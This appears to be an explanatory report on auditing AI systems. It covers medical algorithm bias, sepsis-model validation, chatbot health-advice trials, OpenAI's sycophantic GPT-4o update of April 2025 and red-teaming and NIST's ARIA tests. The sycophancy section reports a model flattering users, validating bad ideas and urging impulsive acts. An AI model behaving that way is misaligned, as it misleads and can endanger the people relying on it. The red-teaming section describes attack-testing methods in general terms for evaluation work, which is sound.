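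To estimate the size of the bias, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real program would probably achieve less, because it has to predict illness and the simulation used the actual figures. The team also trained three new programs on the hospital's data, identical except for the target:

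| What the program predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the prediction target from costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made predictions of spending less accurate, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore call the manufacturer's original choice reasonable. It was also normal in the industry. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used programs by how accurately they predicted costs.

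Doctors made the final decisions about most patients but corrected little of the bias. Of the people who joined the care programme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if the sickest patients at each score level had been chosen.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the target with a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the study came out, the researchers and the manufacturer were still working on a version for hospitals to use.

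The number of diagnosed conditions is itself a proxy for health. People who seldom see a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses, so the real gap could be larger than the measured one. More recently, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) proposed AEquity, a metric for detecting bias directly in medical data, in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. They noted that most earlier work had tried to repair the models instead.

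### A sepsis alarm at another hospital

Doctors can treat sepsis if they recognise it early, but its first signs resemble those of many other illnesses. Epic Systems, which sells electronic medical record software to more than half of American hospitals, offers a model that updates every patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Epic built the original version using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an independent test in 2021, based on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system.

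Both Epic and the researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). If S₁ is the score of a randomly chosen patient with sepsis and S₀ the score of a randomly chosen patient without it, then:

AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½P(S₁ = S₀)

Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the Michigan team found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A score of 0.63 means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model ranked the patient with sepsis higher about 63 times out of 100.

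The AUC covers all possible thresholds at once, so it doesn't give the number of alarms at any one of them. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%). It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already spotted many of those cases. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, so the model flagged 38 stays for each patient an alert might have helped.

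The lower score was due to differences in method as well as the change of hospital. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after clinicians had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

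University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when it had only data from before a patient received tests or treatment. Much of its apparent ability to predict sepsis seems to have come from signs that a doctor was already worried about the patient.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It addressed criticisms of the original's method and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. They set the threshold at each one so that the new version would catch 60% of the sepsis cases it could score:

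| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version beat the old one everywhere, and this time Epic's own figures for it, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the independent results. The study also gives better evidence than the 2021 test of how location affects performance, because it used one definition of sepsis throughout. Even with that single definition, the original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems.

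The usefulness of the new version also depends on local conditions. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss many more cases than expected. Epic also advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless standard blood test results are available, and at Michigan 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria before then (last column of the table). If the model catches 60% of the remaining 70%, it catches only about 42% of all cases.

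The way researchers count predictions can make a model look more accurate than a nurse would find it. The usual method takes each patient's highest score before sepsis begins. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the second version in 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 by the usual method but 0.62 when they judged every score separately. The chance that an alert was right fell from 14.5% to 4%. Judging every score separately is closer to a nurse's job, because a nurse has to respond to the current score without knowing whether it will be the patient's highest.

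Wong and colleagues also compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no major exceptions. They looked at each characteristic separately, not at combined groups such as older Black women, and did not test whether the model reduces deaths.

As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan test, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

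### People with chatbots

Hospital software reaches patients through trained staff, but patients often use chatbots without that help. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 British adults in 2024 that tested what difference this makes. Its lead author, Andrew Bean, also led the survey of 445 benchmark papers.

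Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action in each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions for each scenario. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

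The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios directly:

| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using the models did much worse than the models alone. Fewer than 34.5% of them named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% chose the right course of action. They did about as well as the control group at choosing a course of action, but the control group was better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, those odds would mean that about 47% of the control group did.

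In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and more came out later in only seven of those. Even a small omission could change the model's advice. Two people described a severe headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told the one who mentioned that the headache came on suddenly to seek emergency care, and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

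Even more was lost after the model had given a good answer. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, so at least half of the people who received a correct suggestion left it out of their final answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants listed 1.3, of which 39% were right, so they picked out the good suggestions hardly better than chance. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

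Cheaper tests would not have predicted this. The researchers picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20%.

The study also replaced the human participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, better than people did. But they behaved too uniformly, with all ten choosing correctly or all ten choosing wrongly in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Their results only weakly predicted the scenarios in which people would choose the right course of action, and did not predict those in which people would name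 a relevant condition.

The participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to read about invented symptoms. Someone in real pain might describe their symptoms better, or might panic. But the control group had the same limitation, so it does not easily explain why the chatbots failed to help.

### Whether newer models change the picture

All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expected later models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether people using them would benefit. The 2026 evaluations mostly test better models but still don't include real users.

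OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health feature, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 written cases in 16 versions each, varying details such as the patient's race and sex. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each version. In 52% of responses to emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

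That figure comes from 64 responses to only four cases covering two illnesses, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses about strokes and other textbook emergencies. The study found a more disturbing fault in ChatGPT Health's suicide safeguard. A banner offering help appeared in all 16 responses when a patient reported thoughts of taking pills, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same case.

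Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, questioned the headline figure. They tested six other recent models on the same cases, using one version of each. On the four emergency cases, the models recommended too little urgency in 17% of responses to the original prompt, but in 50% of free-text responses to a patient-style message. All the free-text responses counted as too little urgency had advised same-day care, which the scorers placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. On a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 responses when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could use its own words.

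The reply weakens the claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of emergencies, but it doesn't show that the advice is safe. Many of the free answers told patients to go to hospital if they had some further sign. Neither study tested whether a frightened person would check for the sign and then go, which is the kind of question Bean and colleagues tested with people.

A chatbot's stated confidence would not help such a person much. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 96% of the chatbots' confidence ratings were high, including the ratings for all 23 emergencies they missed.

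Even doctors have trouble telling good advice from bad. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined cases where a doctor and a model disagreed. When the model cited a source that the doctor thought supported its answer, doctors who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%. But doctors who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. A feature that makes a model more persuasive can therefore improve or harm care, depending on how often the model is wrong.

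The best evidence from ordinary use comes from *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), which found 15,555 conversations about health in the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Another AI model rated the safety of each reply, and classed 21% of the conversations as high-risk in Nigeria, 22% in India and Brazil, and 26% in Pakistan. These shares rose by 13 to 17 percentage points when the ratings also accounted for what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. Exercise advice, for example, may be harmless in general but dangerous for someone who has just had surgery.

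The share of high-risk conversations rose with each generation of models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. People may have brought harder questions to better models or talked to them for longer, so the rise does not prove that the models became more dangerous. Length matters because each conversation took the rating of its worst reply. If every reply had a 5% chance of a bad rating, a conversation with five replies would be high-risk 23% of the time. The ratings also measure risk, not injury, and no doctors checked them. Still, the study does not support the idea that newer models have solved the problem.

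Evidence about particular groups of patients remains thin. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients, a gap that was not statistically significant. But their data are compatible with a gap anywhere from 8 percentage points in favour of Black patients to 14 against them, so the test could not rule out a serious disparity. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's volunteers came from an online job platform and do not represent their countries. But their data include carers, whom tests often leave out and who may not know how a patient's pain feels or when it began. In Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations were about someone in their care, compared with 1% of men's.

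### What a medical audit has to contain

Before checking a medical tool's accuracy, an auditor has to check whether it predicts the right thing. The auditor should find out exactly what the developer trained the tool to predict, then take groups of patients with equal scores and compare them on a different measure of the need the tool is meant to serve. For a tool that allocates care, that measure could be laboratory results or later emergencies. A hospital can make this comparison with its own records, even if the vendor keeps the model secret.

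It also needs local validation, ideally with the system running silently, so that its alerts cannot affect the treatments later used to identify cases. The test has to use the hospital's own threshold, count alerts as staff will receive them, and include patients whom the system cannot score. This need not take long. With 200 sepsis cases, a hospital could estimate a 60% detection rate to within about 7 percentage points. If 2.2% of patients develop sepsis, as at MetroHealth, finding 200 cases takes about 9,000 patient encounters, which MetroHealth handles in roughly five weeks.

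Finally, the audit needs a test with the people who will use the tool, and a control group who do what they would have done without it. Such trials are practical. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) and *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, January 2026) both report randomised trials of chatbots built for more specific tasks than ChatGPT.

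Breaking the results down by patient group is harder. A trial needs about 390 people with the tool and 390 without it to have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 43% to 53% in correct decisions. In a representative sample, a group that makes up 5% of the population would contribute only about 20 people to each half of the trial. To find out whether the tool works for that group, an auditor has to deliberately recruit several hundred of its members.

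## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

Medical researchers learned more about chatbots by watching people use them than by scoring the models alone, but a trial with users is much less informative if it measures only whether they like the product. In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on a small share of its users, who preferred it to the old version. The company released the update to everyone, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people and encouraged bad ideas.

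Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI's first, short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million at the time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May, describes the checks before release. For the *New York Times* report *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Their report adds to OpenAI's account and differs from it on one important point.

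OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one user jokingly pitched a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

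### The checks before release

| Check | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
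| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the release process. The risk was well known. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The safety tests mostly focused on users who wanted to cause harm, but a flattering model endangers users with no bad intentions.

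The two accounts differ over how clearly the testers described the problem. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing because some testers were more worried about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, found the update too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three of them said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the testers had identified the problem fairly precisely, even if nobody recorded it as a formal objection.

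OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

### How good ratings can produce a worse model

In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt and OpenAI rates them using several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training then makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

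Suppose someone asks whether to put their savings into a weak business idea. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the older signals and 0.5 on the new one, because some people dislike the advice. A flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the new signal has weight w and the older signals together have weight 1 − w, the total scores are:

Candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

Flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

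The two are equal when w is about 0.43. Below that weight, training favours the candid answer, and above it the flattering one. Two changes that each shifted 0.25 of the weight towards pleasing users would look harmless in separate tests, but together they would make training favour the flattering answer. OpenAI suspects something similar happened. Changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial, but in combination they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

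The trial was a poor check on this training because both relied on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI had trained the model to earn users' approval, and the trial showed that users approved. People can rate an answer within seconds, before they know whether the advice was good. Return visits are also weak evidence because they don't distinguish people who have become dependent on the chatbot from people who find it useful.

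Averages also conceal harm to small groups. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a trial with 100,000 users, that would be about 70 people. If an update made all 70 worse but pleased another 2,000 users, its average rating would probably rise.

User ratings may still be only part of the explanation. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three small open models at successive stages of training. They were mainly interested in preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers and which many researchers blame for sycophancy. These are the scores just before and just after it:

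| Model | Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | Sides with the user's stated opinion | Protects the user's self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 53% → 48% | 92% → 92% | 77% → 74% |
| OLMo 3 | 61% → 64% | 80% → 82% | 84% → 88% |
| Tülu 3 | 51% → 45% | 85% → 92% | 75% → 74% |

Preference training raised only four of the nine scores, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models had already acquired most of their sycophancy from ordinary text and example answers. This suggests that removing a bad reward signal may only return a model to its previous level of flattery. The result does not refute OpenAI's explanation, because none of the three models learned from the live ratings of a mass-market chatbot.

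### The restored version

OpenAI seems to have replaced the flattering update with a version that was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company went back to a version from late March because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had implicitly criticised that version too when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, instead identifies the restored model as one from November 2024. In its own accounts, OpenAI says only that it was an earlier version with more balanced behaviour.

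If the *Times* is right, public complaints exposed the absurd flattery in two days, but a milder form remained for months. Users can easily notice a sudden change for the worse, but they are less likely to object to a chatbot that has always agreed with them.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to doing this based on testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

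There is good evidence that OpenAI added the tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety document for the model that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, reports progress in reducing sycophancy. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists sycophancy scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for the version that reasons before answering, where lower is better (*Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*). In early live trials, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*.

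In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three measures of how much an update to GPT-5 had improved its replies:

| Subject | Acceptable replies in automated tests, August → October version | Fall in undesired replies since GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use since August |
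|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% → 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% → 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 42% | 80% |

All three measures improved, but by different amounts. In the first row, the share of unacceptable replies in the automated tests fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. Clinicians saw a drop of only 39%, even though they compared the new version with the older GPT-4o. The automated scores are the least independent of the three because OpenAI defined a good reply, trained the model to follow that definition and graded the results with its own software. The clinicians' judgements are better evidence, although the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

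The August version's 27% is also awkward for OpenAI, which had said in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. Both figures can be correct, because the new test deliberately consists of hard cases. But GPT-5, though safer than GPT-4o, evidently still had a lot of room for improvement.

It is harder to establish whether OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches. Test scores don't show what a company does when the results conflict with its commercial goals. An auditor would need a record of the launches that testers opposed, including what the company decided and why. The commercial pressure continued. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a target of increasing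 daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### What a sycophancy score measures

A company that adds a sycophancy test still has to choose which kind of sycophancy to measure, and that choice can change the score greatly. Yang and colleagues found that after preference training, SmolLM3 gave up correct answers in 48% of cases but sided with the user's opinion in 92%. A company could report either number as the model's "sycophancy".

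The wording of a test also affects its result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which asking "are you sure?" made models change their answers 46% of the time, and another in which the score changed substantially when users phrased a claim as a question instead of a statement. It also reports a concern that researchers usually let another AI model judge whether a reply is sycophantic, without checking that people would agree.

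A test of how often a model gives in to objections is better if it also counts the cases where an objection moves the model from a wrong answer to a right one. Otherwise, a model that never changed its answers would score very well, but it would be useless to someone who had spotted a real mistake. For personal advice, where there may be no right answer, researchers can compare the model's responses with people's. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a study by Cheng and colleagues in which AI systems validated users' actions more often than humans did, even when the behaviour was unsafe or unethical.

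### Distressed users and the court cases

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not show how often the chatbot caused or worsened a crisis, because some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had one anyway. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.2 million people at the 800 million weekly users the *Times* reported. These people were potentially at risk, but the estimate also does not show how many of them ChatGPT harmed.

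Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have turned to the chatbot more. Either way, the finding is a reason not to treat more use as a sign of success.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and became his "suicide coach", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). He had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, so the update of 25 April cannot explain how those conversations started.

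Many more cases have followed. In February 2026 a California judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). MLex describes all 12 as wrongful death cases, but the plaintiffs' motion discusses eight, five of which claim wrongful death, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. These rulings concern where and when courts will hear the cases, not whether ChatGPT contributed to a death.

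Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Their main allegation is that the company made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement, whereas OpenAI has described the April update as a mistake in training and review. Internal records of what testers said and how managers responded could help a court decide between these explanations.

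### Who may stop a release

Testers' vague unease cannot decide every launch, even if the April update seems to show that OpenAI should have listened to them. Experienced testers get used to a product and may dislike any change to it. Giving them a veto would also put the taste of a few employees ahead of the preferences of millions of users. People can also feel uneasy about a safer model. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users complained that the safer model was colder and that they had lost a friend.

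False alarms could be common even with good testers. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates are bad, and testers object to 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. If the company cancelled every update they objected to, it would stop 8 bad updates and lose 18 good ones.

The numbers look much better if an objection only delays a launch while someone investigates. In April 2025, OpenAI could have written 200 prompts in which users proposed bad ideas and given them to the old and new versions. If the old version endorsed 10% of the ideas and the new one 25%, the test used earlier for hiring software would give a z of about 3.9. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 tests. Writing and grading the prompts might take a few days.

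A written stop rule could require this. For example, if two testers independently described the same fault, and the company's own rules for its models discouraged it, the company would delay the launch until someone had tested for it. The April update would probably have met that condition by the *Times* account, but it might not have by OpenAI's, in which nobody had explicitly named sycophancy. Testers therefore need to write down the replies that bother them as well as reporting a feeling.

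The rule also has to name the person who can lift the pause. OpenAI's promise to block launches on "qualitative signals" does not specify how strong the signals must be or who decides. That person should not be a manager whose success depends on usage figures, because the testers' evidence may contradict those figures. Whoever overrules the testers should record the reasons before the launch. The pause could end after a week unless the new test finds a problem, so that a vague objection cannot hold up an update forever.

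## Red-teaming and field tests of whole applications

Some of OpenAI's testers felt that the April 2025 update was slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery. In a red-team exercise, the organisers choose a harm in advance, tell testers what to look for and set rules for judging whether they found it. The target can be a language model alone or a whole application, which combines a model with instructions, data sources and an interface.

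### How a red-team exercise works

Organisers have a lot of freedom in designing these exercises. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. Some organisers told testers little more than to make the AI behave badly, while others named one risk and divided it into subcategories. Some exercises lasted 30 minutes and others two weeks. The testers ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals.

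The choice of testers affects which failures an exercise can find. A security specialist may know how to get around a refusal, but a nurse is more likely to notice a dangerous dose. Organisers also have to define a failure precisely enough for two people to agree on it. For a meal planner, "unsafe advice" is vague, but anyone can check whether a recipe contains an ingredient the user is allergic to. The definition should also cover refusals of harmless requests, or an application that refused everything would pass.

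Someone other than the tester should then grade each finding by how much harm it could do and how much skill it takes to reproduce. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the grader also needs to repeat each attack. An attack that works one time in ten still has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. After the developer fixes a fault, testers should try variations as well as the original attack, in case the fix blocks only the exact wording.

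Feffer and colleagues also tested how much the instructions affect the results. They took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An AI model followed the 45 resulting versions to attack five openly available models, and another model graded 20,812 of the responses:

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
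|---|---|
| With worked examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Broad harm / narrower harm / one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

Red-teaming sometimes found fewer failures when the instructions were more precise. When the instructions were about physical harm in general, 13.9% of attacks on one well-guarded model succeeded. When they were about a specific and severe physical harm, the model refused more often and the rate fell to 5.3%. An auditor who used only the specific version would have thought the model safer than one who used the general version.

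The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence than the rest, because these features came with the five original instructions, and other differences between those instructions may explain the results. The simulations also involved no human testers. But the kind of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as the choice of target model did (1.31). Feffer and colleagues therefore want organisers to publish their instructions with their results, or at least describe the instructions if the full text could help attackers.

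### Why a count of attacks is not a failure rate

In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Virginia. They found 139 new ways to break them, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. This is a worrying number, but it doesn't show how often the systems would fail an ordinary user. The failure rate in ordinary use depends on what people ask as well as how the system responds. If s is the share of conversations of a particular kind and f is the failure rate for that kind, then:

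Overall failure rate = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + s₃f₃ + …

A red-team exercise can help estimate how often the requests that testers tried cause failures (f), but not how common such requests are in ordinary use (s). Suppose testers make 2,000 attempts and 100 succeed, a rate of 5%. If one ordinary conversation in 10,000 resembles these attempts, a million conversations will include 100 of them and produce about five failures. A more mundane fault that affects one routine request in 1,000 could produce nearly 1,000 failures, and testers looking for something else might never see it.

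Even the 5% can be misleading, because testers learn from each other and reuse attacks that work. The 100 successes might all exploit one weakness. If the testers had found nothing, that would only have put an upper limit on the failure rate for the attacks they tried. A single success still matters when the harm is severe, because a determined attacker needs only one attack that works.

### ARIA: three tests of the same applications

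NIST, the US standards institute, set up a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) that combines model testing, red-teaming and field testing. According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing checks whether an application can do what its developer claims, red-teaming puts it under stress, and field testing examines how people normally use it. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot.

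The pilot used three harmless scenarios as stand-ins for more serious ones. A television guide had to discuss a series without revealing the plot, which represented protecting private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect the user's diet, which represented avoiding risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. A travel planner called Pathfinder had to avoid confidently stating false information. These scenarios are safe to give to the public, but their construct validity is uncertain because an application that keeps a plot twist secret may not protect a medical record.

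For model testing, NIST used 16 fixed prompts across the three scenarios. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the red-teaming was open to any adult living in the United States and that 457 people enrolled. NIST ran the red-teaming with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI. Field testers received an everyday goal, such as planning a meal around their own dietary needs, and chatted for as long as they liked. Both groups then filled in questionnaires. NIST asked red-teamers how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked, so that it could calculate a success rate.

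NIST (2025) reports that seven annotators assessed 508 conversations. An application broke the rules if it released prohibited information or withheld information that the user was allowed to have. The annotators often found this hard to judge, and in 111 of one set of 741 decisions, they could not tell.

NIST published detailed scores for three applications, one for each scenario. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain that these scores draw on 196 annotated sessions and on the opinions of 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers. Each answer becomes a number from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk. NIST summarises the answers to each question, combines the questions into separate scores for annotators and users, and averages those two to get a score for each kind of test. Model testing has only annotators' scores. The application's overall score is the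 highest of the three:

| Kind of test | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (highest of the three) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each application scored worst on a different test. The travel planner did very well on fixed prompts but less well with people. The television guide did worst with ordinary users, who weren't trying to break it. The meal planner did badly on fixed prompts but much better with people. No one could have predicted the order of these results from any one test, just as Amsterdam's tests on past applications did not predict the bias in its live pilot.

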